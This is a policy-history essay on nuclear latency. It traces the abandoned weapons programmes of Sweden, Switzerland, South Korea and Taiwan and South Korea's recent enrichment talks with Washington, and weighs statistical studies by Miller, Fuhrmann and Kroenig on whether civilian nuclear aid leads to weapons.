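In 1961 a military working party considered producing plutonium at Ågesta, a power reactor near Stockholm, and estimated a yield of 18 to 20 kilograms a year (Jonter, 2001, *Sweden and the Bomb*). That is more than two significant quantities. But Ågesta was due to use American heavy water, and military use would have violated an agreement with the United States. Sweden also had no reprocessing plant. A shared European plant was under construction in Belgium, and the working party doubted that there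 was a civilian case for building one in Sweden before engineers had seen how the Belgian plant performed. The shared plant therefore made a national one harder to justify on civilian grounds, an effect of international ownership that the 1946 consultants would have welcomed.

Sweden's parliament had tried to separate defence from weapons development. Prime Minister Tage Erlander's Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, so in July 1958 he got parliament to postpone the decision and allow only "protection research" into defending the country against nuclear attack. A 1960 directive barred FOA from research aimed at technical and economic information for making weapons. In the spring and summer of that year, AB Atomenergi completed detailed studies for FOA on how to produce weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staffing.

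Olof Forssberg, who investigated the matter for the government, concluded that FOA had stayed within its limits. Jonter disagrees, and the plutonium studies support him. FOA could perhaps be defended on the grounds that it was gathering information for the supreme commander, whom the directive did not bind, but then the directive would have restricted FOA very little. The ban disappeared from FOA's directives in 1962. It would have been hard to apply anyway, because scientists who studied the effects of an enemy's weapons also learned how to design their own.

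### Why Sweden gave up

Combining the two programmes was supposed to save money, but it made the military wait for civilian reactors that were running late. In 1959 planners expected a first weapon in 1966, but three years later they had moved the date to 1972.

American enriched uranium then became so cheap that civilian planners wanted it for Marviken, a new reactor that the military had come to prefer to Ågesta. The fuel would come with American inspections, which ruled out using it for weapons. Jonter says the United States had lowered the price to limit the spread of weapons, but Glenn Seaborg, the head of the AEC, denied any political motive when a Swedish scientist asked him in 1963. From 1965 the civilian programme took no account of military needs.

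Support was also falling among the public and in the armed forces. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes wanted nuclear weapons and 36 per cent opposed them. By 1965, only 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent were against. A 1962 study estimated that 100 weapons would cost between 2.7 and 5 per cent of the defence budget, depending on the schedule. This was affordable, but the army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money, and the air force was worried about losing a new fighter aircraft.

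Erlander had supported a Swedish bomb in the early 1950s, but by 1961 he thought it would make Sweden more vulnerable. In 1960 the United States had decided to oppose a Swedish bomb and to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. Jonter found no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government it was ready to help, but Swedish commanders seem to have come to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them.

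In 1966 the Swedish government refused to fund the preparations FOA wanted, and in 1968 Sweden signed the NPT. The military had estimated in 1965 that production would take five and a half years from a decision to build. The Swedish journalist Christer Larsson later claimed that six months would have been enough. Jonter rejects this because Sweden still needed a reprocessing plant and more heavy water free of foreign conditions. FOA had used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its research.

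### Switzerland's plans on paper

The Swiss government set up an atomic energy commission under the physicist Paul Scherrer in 1945 and secretly instructed it to study a Swiss bomb. In 1958 the government said publicly that the army needed the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones, to protect the country's neutrality. Voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in 1962.

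Switzerland had no separate military reactors. According to a Swiss assessment quoted by Cerutti, military use depended closely on civilian progress, the reverse of what had happened in the great powers. The research centre at Würenlingen had a heavy-water reactor, Diorit, and a national company founded in 1961 built another at Lucens, mostly with federal money. An accident destroyed the Lucens reactor on 21 January 1969. According to the Swiss National Museum's *Switzerland’s brush with nuclear disaster* (2026), the accident also ended hopes of an entirely Swiss-made reactor.

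Lucens could have given Switzerland experience useful for making plutonium, but the government's wish for a national reactor industry is enough to explain why it paid for the project. The plans for a bomb had already lost much of their support before the accident. In 1964 parliament learned that new Mirage fighters would cost far more than it had approved, and it cut the order from 100 to 57. The scandal discredited the officers and officials who wanted expensive new weapons. The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) also cites a shortage of uranium and says the work never got beyond theory.

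Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 under pressure from the superpowers but did not ratify it until 1977. A small official committee kept studying the nuclear option in secret until the government dissolved it in 1988. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), written for the federal administration, covers this period. Switzerland hedged for much of this time but had little latency, because it had neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing plant.

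### South Korea's French plant

South Korea had a security treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil, but its government doubted that the troops would stay. In July 1970 the Nixon administration said it would withdraw some of them, and a division left the following year. Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, says President Park Chung-hee considered a bomb because of the planned withdrawal. Park founded institutes to work on fissile material and missiles, and his officials negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant. They also wanted a Canadian power reactor that burned natural uranium.

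Accounts of Park's aim differ. A secret report to Kissinger, in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017), said Park had told scientists to build bombs by 1977. American intelligence thought South Korea could have bombs by 1980, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* discusses a later CIA report, which says Park authorised work on weapons technology in late 1974 to create a long-term option. The CIA's account is closer to hedging than to a decision to build bombs, although a French reprocessing plant would have brought him nearer to a bomb whichever he intended.

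India's test in May 1974 had made suppliers more cautious. Canada wanted South Korea to join the NPT before buying the reactor, and South Korea joined in April 1975. Two months later Park said publicly that his country would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American protection.

American officials warned South Korea that the French plant would endanger the wider security relationship and loans for an American power reactor. The French and Canadian governments cooperated with the American effort to stop the plant, according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. South Korea ended the French negotiations in January 1976, and Park suspended the weapons programme that December, though some work continued. In 1982 General Chun Doo-hwan, who had taken power after Park's assassination and wanted American support, dissolved the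 weapons and missile institutes.

The same year, scientists in Seoul separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, without telling the IAEA. In 2000 others used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. South Korea disclosed the experiments in 2004, more than 20 years after the first, and said its government had not authorised them. The encyclopedia article *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction* notes that the IAEA's board made no formal finding of non-compliance. The amounts were tiny, and South Korea cooperated with the inspectors, whereas North Korea had obstructed them.

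### Taiwan's Canadian reactor

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, alarmed Taiwan's leaders, who feared that American protection would not deter a nuclear attack. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, published by Thinking Taiwan, cites an American intelligence estimate that the test led directly to the founding of a military research institute where the weapons programme began. In 1967 the defence ministry proposed acquiring the means to produce plutonium. The physicist Wu Ta-you, President Chiang Kai-shek's science adviser, opposed the plan and helped stop it, according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security.

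Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada in 1969 for its civilian nuclear institute. The reactor began running in 1973, and the institute's scientists also worked on separating plutonium. In 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan redirect its research from weapons to electricity, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed. Taiwan closed a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material and abandoned another heavy-water reactor, according to a memorandum to President Carter quoted by the Taipei Times (2007).

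American specialists kept visiting Taiwan, and in 1978 they found signs of a secret enrichment programme, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. Chiang had to give another assurance. The American embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping its weapons "option open", according to a later Archive publication.

In the 1980s Taiwan secretly began building another plant to separate plutonium. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in the programme, was passing information to the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Chiang, by then president, died that month, so his successor, Lee Teng-hui, had to deal with the American demands. By March, under American pressure, Taiwan had stopped work on the plant and shut down the research reactor,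 the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1988).

### The same reactor in India and Taiwan

Taiwan's reactor was the same type and size as India's CIRUS, so the reactor cannot explain why India tested a device and Taiwan did not.

The two countries differed more in their other equipment. India's reprocessing plant was starting up in 1964, ten years before its test. Taiwan had only laboratories when the Americans intervened in 1977, and it never finished the plant it began in the 1980s. The lack of a plant explains much of why Taiwan got less far than India, but Taiwan lacked one largely because the United States opposed every attempt to get it.

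Taiwan was especially vulnerable to American pressure. It relied on the United States for weapons and for help against China, and it needed imported fuel for the reactors that supplied about half of its electricity by the mid-1980s. India wanted American fuel for its Tarapur power station, but it was non-aligned, mined its own uranium, and depended less on the United States for its security.

Taiwan was also inspected more closely than India. India kept its own records for CIRUS, and neither Canada nor the IAEA could inspect it freely. The IAEA inspected Taiwan's reactor even after Taiwan lost its seat at the agency in 1971, and American teams also visited the institute. These inspections made it harder to remove fuel unnoticed. They were less useful for finding an undeclared plant, which is why Chang's information was so valuable in 1988.

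In both countries a small group controlled the programme, but its members did not all agree. Wu argued openly against the bomb within the government, and Chang later secretly informed on the programme. In India, the few scientists and officials who knew about the test kept it quiet, and Gandhi could present the result as a national achievement.

India also acted first. Before 1974, American officials had written warnings but made little effort to enforce them. By 1977, they had seen a supposedly peaceful reactor supply material for a nuclear explosive. If Taiwan had been ready to separate plutonium in 1972, it might have met less resistance. Some of the pressure that stopped Taiwan and South Korea therefore resulted from India's success.

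### Protection, pressure, cost and norms

The table compares four common explanations for why these programmes ended.

| Explanation | Sweden | Switzerland | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protection | No treaty, but officers expected help | No treaty | Treaty and troops, with doubts about both | Treaty until 1980 |
| Threatened loss of support | Indirect, through fuel and missiles | Pressure to join the NPT | Direct and strong | Direct and strong |
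| Cost | Important once the services had to compete | Important after the Mirage affair | Secondary | Secondary |
| Norms against the bomb | Strong by the 1960s | Too weak to win the 1962 vote | Little public debate | Little public debate, but opposition from Wu |

A formal security guarantee was neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a weapons programme. South Korea had one when Park began his programme, and Taiwan gave up its own eight years after its treaty with the United States had ended. Confidence in American help mattered more than a treaty. Because South Korea and Taiwan depended on that help, they feared losing it, and Washington could put pressure on them by threatening to withdraw it.

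Threats best explain why South Korea and Taiwan stopped when they did. They worked better at stopping particular plants than at ending the wish for a bomb, since both governments resumed some work after promising to stop. Similar pressure failed to stop Pakistan. France, which had also cooperated with the United States over South Korea, gave in to American pressure in 1978 and backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan still built a bomb because it had Khan's centrifuges.

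Cost mattered most where a bomb competed with weapons that officers wanted more. Sweden could have afforded 100 warheads, and Pakistan and North Korea, which were much poorer, later paid for theirs. As for norms, Erlander's change of mind and the Swedish campaign against the bomb are good evidence that opinion can end a programme, but in Switzerland most voters refused to rule out a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan both joined the NPT and kept pursuing the bomb option, although membership made their conduct easier to challenge.

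Dependence on the United States is a good explanation for why South Korea and Taiwan stopped, but only part of the explanation for Sweden. Switzerland hardly had a programme to stop. We cannot tell from these four cases how often the same pressures fail, because all four programmes ended.

### What the four countries kept

Most of the knowledge remained after weapons work stopped. Swedish weapons researchers moved into materials science and disarmament, and some helped Sweden's negotiators in Geneva. Sweden kept operating power reactors. In 2012 it sent the United States about 3 kilograms of plutonium left over from its early research.

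Switzerland kept about 20 kilograms of separated plutonium from Diorit, or two and a half significant quantities, until it sent the material to the United States in 2016. It therefore had a larger stock than Sweden at the end of the weapons studies, although the Swedish programme had been far more serious. Taiwan lost more of its capability because the United States removed used fuel from the Canadian reactor. Taiwan also shut down its last operating power reactor in May 2025.

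South Korea kept the strongest combination of skills. It builds and exports power reactors, makes long-range missiles and has a large stock of used fuel. It has no working enrichment or reprocessing plant, but is now asking for American support to acquire both.

### Seoul's new agreement with Washington

In 1976 the United States forced South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant. In November 2025 it said it supported "the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The text, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), requires any step to comply with American law and the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement. The United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines.

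South Korea says it needs enrichment to secure its fuel supply and reprocessing to manage its used fuel. In Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025), its national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, called the purpose purely economic. The fuel supply argument is reasonable for a country with more than 20 power reactors and no enrichment plant. The case for reprocessing is weaker, since Japan has spent decades and trillions of yen on it and still struggles to use the plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* warns that the same plants could supply material for weapons, at a time when South Koreans are debating whether to have their own. Either plant would also conflict with the two Koreas' 1992 declaration.

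In a 2021 poll, 60.1 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to develop nuclear weapons, and later polls have often found support above 70 per cent. Support usually falls when the question mentions sanctions or the loss of American troops, so these figures don't show how many people would accept the consequences. Still, South Korean opinion is very different from Swedish opinion in 1965, and a South Korean leader who wanted a bomb would face less public resistance than Erlander did. Eliot Kang, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

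The two governments opened formal talks on 2 June 2026. The South Korean news agency Newspim reported that by July the discussions on enrichment and reprocessing were going much more slowly than expected. The talks were part of a wider deal that included $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. South Korea's national security office has acknowledged that delays to the investment held up the security talks, which had effectively been stalled since June, according to *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026).

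On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a strategy for building nuclear-powered submarines. Work is due to start in 2027, and the first boat is due to enter service in the late 2030s. The government still has no agreement on fuel. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that it wants a separate military arrangement like the one that lets the United States help Australia acquire such submarines. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and analysts in Seoul expect them to examine any transfer of nuclear technology more closely. Members of South Korea's two main parties plan to visit Washington after their parliamentary session ends in December to seek the Democrats' support, according to Financial News.

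Until South Korea has its own enrichment plant, the United States can influence the programme by withholding consent or fuel, as it did with Sweden and Taiwan. Once the plant is running, a later American government that changed its mind would have to persuade South Korea to close it.

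## Does civilian nuclear technology make weapons more likely?

Taiwan and India had the same type of research reactor, but only India tested a nuclear device. Individual histories like these cannot show how much civilian technology raises the overall risk, so political scientists have compared most of the world's countries over half a century. Their results seem to conflict. Fuhrmann concluded in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that peaceful nuclear aid helps weapons spread, even when it consists only of training or a reactor. Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that most writers had exaggerated the danger of nuclear power programmes.

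Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different things. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, Miller counted power reactors, and others have looked at help with enrichment and reprocessing. The 1946 report put these activities in different classes, so each study tests a different part of the report's line between safe and dangerous activities.

### Countries with power reactors

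There are good reasons to expect power reactors to lead to weapons. They make plutonium, they require nuclear engineers, and they give a government an excuse to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The agency that runs them may also push for a bomb to increase its budget or prestige.

Miller found 28 states that had or started building a power reactor between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. He used a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, who defines pursuit as an important step towards a bomb, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

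Seventeen countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity. Ten of them had a nuclear power programme at some point during the pursuit, but the power programme came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began to pursue weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor started up eleven months after its weapons programme began. Iran began its weapons programme during its war with Iraq, when it had suspended work on its reactor at Bushehr.

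The figure of 28 is less impressive than it looks. Seven of these states, including Ukraine and Slovakia, inherited their reactors at independence, and four never finished building a reactor. Several of the remaining 17 were Soviet allies, and Moscow used its fuel supplies and inspections to control what they did.

A list of restrained countries also needs a comparison, since most countries without reactors never pursued weapons either. Miller examined every country in every year from 1954 to 2000. He checked whether a country with a power programme in one year started a weapons programme in the next, to avoid attributing to reactors any weapons programmes that had come first. The table shows the rates he found and the number of weapons programmes they imply.

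| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 592 | 1 | 0.17 per cent |
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25 per cent |
| Running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51 per cent |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20 per cent |

Countries with a running reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than others. If reactors under construction are also counted, countries with a power programme started weapons programmes at two and a half times the rate of others. That gap depends on only four weapons programmes, and one this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if reactors made no difference. A rough calculation that treats every country-year as independent puts the risk between slightly lower than in other countries and about eight times as high.

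### The regressions

Rich industrial countries are both more likely to have power reactors and better able to build bombs. Miller used regression, a statistical method for separating such influences, to estimate the effect of reactors alone. He ran nine models, combining three measures of a power programme with three sets of controls. The estimated effect was negative in seven of them, but he could not distinguish it from zero at the usual 95 per cent confidence level in any of the nine.

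The measure that included reactors under construction gave the least reassuring results. After controlling for national income and industry, Miller estimated that a power programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 40 per cent. Industrial capacity, measured by steel and electricity, multiplied the odds by about seven. Without those economic controls, the estimate for power programmes was higher and close to statistical significance, but it was far from significant when he left out Iran.

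He deliberately did not control for anything that a power programme might cause, such as foreign help with enrichment. His estimates should therefore include the indirect risk that a country with reactors will build more dangerous plants to serve them.

Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes and power programmes are both rare, which makes a real effect hard to detect. He argues that if reactors were a major cause of weapons programmes, the estimates would be large and positive, even if imprecise, whereas most are small and negative. This is a good argument against a strong effect, but the data cannot rule out a moderate one. A moderate effect, such as a 40 per cent increase in the odds of a weapons programme, would matter to a government deciding whether to sell reactors to dozens of countries.

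The evidence on whether power programmes help a country finish a bomb is even weaker. Four of the nine countries that had a power programme at the end of their pursuit acquired weapons, compared with three of the eight without one. Miller puts North Korea in the second group because its reactors at Yongbyon had no power lines and the foreign power reactors promised in 1994 were never finished. Counting it in the first group would make the success rates 50 per cent with a power programme and about 29 per cent without. With another scholar's list of weapons programmes, moving North Korea changes which group has the higher success rate.

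### Scrutiny and sanctions

Miller thinks nuclear power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. One political obstacle is the attention these programmes attract, because a country that buys reactors deals with foreign companies, accepts inspectors and gives intelligence agencies visible sites to watch.

To test this, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The agencies underestimated progress in 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with a power programme and in 52 per cent of the others. But they overestimated it in 48 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. They were right in roughly a third of cases in both groups. Reactors apparently made analysts more suspicious without making them better informed. Their suspicion could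 still slow a weapons programme, because governments put pressure on countries they suspect. The sample may be biased, since officials choose which assessments to declassify.

Countries pursuing weapons were also more likely to face American sanctions if they had a nuclear power programme. Those with one were under sanctions in 29 per cent of the years they spent pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for those without. The difference remained after Miller controlled for each country's relations with Washington and for the stricter American laws adopted from 1976.

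Sanctions also do more harm to a country that relies on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries operated power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. At a meeting in Taiwan in 1977, most officials cited the island's need for American reactor fuel as a reason to accept Washington's demands.

Miller's other examples are South Korea, Japan and Sweden. He concedes that these are easy cases for his argument, because all four countries were friendly to the United States and had other reasons to listen to it. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired weapons while they had power programmes. The United States did not impose sanctions on France. South Africa's leaders thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests became more important.

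The effect of sanctions is hard to measure because leaders who expect them may never start a weapons programme. A list of sanctions imposed would then leave out the threats that worked best. The reviewers in an ISSForum roundtable on Miller's later book credit him with accounting for this.

If Miller is right, power reactors have a good record partly because of the fear they caused. He calls that fear a possible "self-defeating prophecy". His results therefore describe reactors under inspection, often with foreign fuel, in a period when the United States had great influence over the trade. By 2017, only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were American exports. Miller expects Washington to have other ways to apply pressure, such as limiting access to American banks, but he does not think they are certain to work.

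Under these conditions, power reactors have been at most a modest cause of weapons programmes. The 1946 consultants expected something similar of the power reactors they called marginal, although those were not meant to make new plutonium. Inspection and dependence on foreign fuel have partly offset the added risk from reactors that do make it.

### Research reactors and training

Miller left research reactors out of his study. He counts India as a country whose power programme came before its pursuit of weapons, even though the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor. His results therefore cannot show whether the consultants were right to classify small research reactors as safe.

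Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. He found that the risk extended to training scientists and supplying research or power reactors, and concluded that no nuclear assistance was "proliferation-proof".

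An agreement is much easier to obtain than a reactor. Miller names 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also among the seven countries that Miller lists as having pursued weapons without a power programme. These five can therefore strengthen the link between agreements and weapons in Fuhrmann's study while weakening the link between reactors and weapons in Miller's. This probably explains a good part of the disagreement between the two studies.

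Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, reached a different result on reactors. In a check on a larger study, he found that countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire weapons in every model he tried, although the result was statistically significant only in some. He suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with countries giving up the bomb in return for help with civilian technology.

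Kroenig's measure gives the same score to a country with a tiny teaching reactor and to India with the 40-megawatt CIRUS, and a count of agreements cannot distinguish them either. The consultants' exemption depended on a research reactor's power and fuel, so neither study directly tests it. Miller mentions Jamaica, Ghana, Norway and Peru among the countries that have had research reactors but no power programme, and none of them is on Way's list of countries that pursued weapons. There is no good statistical reason to treat every research reactor as dangerous, but the fact that most have caused no trouble is a poor reason to approve another reactor like CIRUS.

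The risk from training is harder to isolate, because weapons programmes and other advanced industries all need engineers. Jo and Gartzke found that countries with greater latent capacity were more likely to seek or have weapons. But apart from uranium, their index mostly measures general industrial capacity, which the 1946 report never proposed to restrict.

A more useful 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle (preparing reactor fuel and dealing with it after use) to a higher risk of weapons programmes. A course on handling plutonium is more relevant to a bomb than one on medical isotopes, and a general category of "peaceful training" hides the difference. Fuhrmann's warning about training is plausible for courses on plutonium but goes too far if applied equally to courses on medical isotopes.

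### Help with enrichment and reprocessing

Kroenig focused on what he called sensitive assistance, which included help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, transfers of enough weapons-grade material for a bomb, and help with weapon design. Twelve countries received at least one of these between 1945 and 2000, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, acquired nuclear weapons in that period.

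He estimated that sensitive help increased a country's chance of acquiring weapons in a given year by 711 per cent, to about eight times that of a similar country without help. This estimate allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other influences. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. When he compared recipients with the most similar countries that had received no help, the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent.

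These very large effects are based on only three countries that built a bomb. The result remained statistically significant when Kroenig removed any one of them, but not when he removed two. The data also mix aid for civilian plants with aid that had no peaceful use. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reprocessing plant, and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. China gave Pakistan a weapon design and highly enriched uranium. Five of the twelve countries, including Japan and Egypt, received help only with reprocessing, and none of those five has built a bomb.

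The evidence that enrichment and reprocessing plants make weapons more likely is stronger than the evidence about reactors, because the plants' technical connection to weapons is more direct. That connection also makes the statistics partly circular, since any country that makes its own bomb material must have had such a plant. It is better to compare the countries that have had these plants, most of which never acquired weapons.

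Power programmes are also connected to enrichment and reprocessing plants. According to Miller, 15 of the 21 countries that built such plants without acquiring weapons had a power programme. In the 1970s the United States opposed exports of these plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had justified them as part of a power programme. In every case it stopped the sale, at least partly, or obtained stricter inspection. Power reactors have therefore looked safe partly because governments restricted the plants that would have made them more dangerous. The consultants had relied on a similar restriction when they classed some reactors as safe.

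Miller nevertheless advises Washington not to require its customers to publicly renounce enrichment and reprocessing. He thinks they would buy reactors from Russia or another supplier instead, and that quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions would work better. His advice depends on the willingness of American governments to make such threats, and they did not keep up the pressure on India or Pakistan.

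### Countries that already wanted a bomb

In all these studies, peaceful nuclear aid could be a result of wanting weapons rather than a cause. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has a strong reason to ask for foreign training and nuclear plants. It would then appear in the data as a country that received peaceful aid and later sought weapons, even though the aid did not cause its decision.

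Pakistan's weapons programme began in 1972, two years before it first received sensitive assistance, according to Kroenig's data. China's also began before it received Soviet help. Kroenig's matching method compares countries with similar incomes, rivalries and alliances, but it cannot match them on how badly their leaders wanted a bomb. His results are stronger evidence that enrichment and reprocessing aid helps governments already seeking a bomb than that it leads governments to seek one.

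Suppliers also choose whom to help, and Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they sign civilian agreements mainly for strategic reasons. A country that faces a powerful enemy may therefore attract nuclear aid from that enemy's rivals and also want a bomb to protect itself. Fuhrmann's finding that aid is most dangerous where there is a security threat may mean that the threat makes governments more tempted to misuse the civilian technology they have, or that it led to both the aid and the weapons programme.

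The same problem could make power reactors look safer than they are. If suppliers refuse to sell reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them, the buyers will be countries that were less likely to seek weapons anyway. Miller found only one country, Libya, where foreign governments had prevented construction, and it was already pursuing weapons. He also found that countries with power programmes were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally, which gives them less need for a bomb. His models control for alliances, but they cannot control for unmeasured motives.

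Deciding which countries pursued weapons also requires judgement. Way classes Sweden and Switzerland as having only explored the option, though Swedish planners spent years designing a programme for 100 weapons. He counts Australia and Egypt as having pursued weapons, but American intelligence concluded in 1966 that neither was doing so. Miller repeated his tests with two other lists and again found no significant effect of power programmes on pursuit after allowing for wealth and industry. This makes his result more reliable, but all three lists depend on much the same incomplete historical record.

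The main statistical tests by Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller use data that end in 2000, so they exclude North Korea's first nuclear test, Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent and the first power reactors in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Belarus. Their estimates are based on the years of American dominance and may not apply to a reactor that Russia builds in Turkey.

A supplier can judge the risk of an enrichment or reprocessing plant without knowing whether the customer already wants a bomb. The plant could provide the material for one now, or pass to a later government that might want one. The consultants' decision to call these activities dangerous is well supported either way, although most countries that have carried them out have not built bombs.

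### Does latency bring protection or pressure?

Latency may make a country more or less secure even if it never builds a weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach linked latency to fewer military threats and attacks. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, examined military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

These findings are hard to reconcile fully, but they may partly reflect which countries have the plants. The Netherlands and Japan have powerful friends and arouse little suspicion, so their plants may have little to do with how rarely such countries are attacked. Iran has had neither advantage. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) argue that latency leaves the United States uncertain about a country's intentions. Washington may then decide how to treat the country based on other evidence,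 such as its alliances or its record with inspectors.

The history of attacks on nuclear sites also suggests that intentions matter. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that governments are more likely to attack a nuclear programme when they think its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. According to an introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the programmes in his study of such attacks were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. An enemy may not believe that a programme is peaceful even when inspections provide evidence that it is.

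Mehta and Whitlark predicted that after the 2015 agreement, latency would be more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them. The sanctions and bombing that followed supported this prediction. But Iran had gone far beyond the agreement's limits by the time of the attacks, so its experience is weak evidence about the effects of a Dutch enrichment plant.

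## Which parts of the 1946 line failed, and how was it redrawn?

The studies of civilian programmes support the 1946 consultants most clearly on enrichment and reprocessing, which governments later let any nation carry out. Where the 1946 line failed, it was usually because governments chose not to keep it. From the 1970s they tried to limit the damage with export rules and wider inspection. Most of these measures came years after the need for them was obvious, and none ended national control of enrichment or reprocessing.

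| Activity | Class in 1946 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers | Safe | Held |
| Small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Largely held, but governments dropped the conditions on size and fuel |
| Large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, if supervised | Untested, and wrongly drawn for plutonium fuel |
| Uranium mining | Dangerous | Abandoned by choice, and probably drawn too widely |
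| Enrichment | Dangerous | Rightly drawn, then abandoned by choice and made harder to enforce by technology |
| Plutonium reactors and reprocessing | Dangerous | Rightly drawn, then abandoned by choice |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Held for most countries, but never passed to an international authority |

### The activities called safe

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is a good test of the exemption for tracers because it is also used in weapons. In 1971 an American company asked for looser limits on selling tritium-labelled compounds to the Soviet bloc. In March 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff recommended raising the limit from 10 curies a shipment to 100, which is about a hundredth of a gram of tritium. They had concluded that this amount, in this form, would have no direct military use. The exemption has never caused serious trouble because biologists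 need so little of a tracer.

The exemption for small research reactors depended on low power and denatured fuel. In a 1954 memorandum, Lawrence Hafstad, the AEC's director of reactor development, proposed a similar rule for exports. The United States would supply uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent and cap each country's total so that no country received enough for even a small bomb. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace today's 20 per cent threshold to this memorandum. Hafstad expected most customers to want very low-power reactors, but American companies sold much larger ones, and the fuel in a single reactor could come close to the cap.

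In 1958 the United States gave up the enrichment limit as well, mainly to improve the reactors' performance. By 1978 it had exported almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium for research reactors, or more than 600 significant quantities if most of it was weapons-grade. No country is known to have made a bomb from such fuel. Iraq began preparing to do so in 1990, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

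Changing the fuel cannot make a large research reactor safe. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) compares two 40-megawatt reactors, the size of CIRUS. One burns natural uranium and makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. The other burns weapons-grade uranium and makes less than 100 grams of plutonium, but it needs about 30 kilograms of fresh fuel a year, which could itself be used in a weapon. Either way, the owner handles roughly one significant quantity a year. CIRUS had little in common with the reactors that the consultants had exempted in 1946 beyond being called a research reactor, though some historians would count it as a failure of that exemption.

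Nobody built the power reactors that the consultants described, so the exemption for them was never properly tested. It relied on denaturing, which Time called the "heart & soul" of the report. For uranium, denaturing has held up fairly well, since ordinary reactor fuel is useless in a bomb without further enrichment, although it produces plutonium in the reactor.

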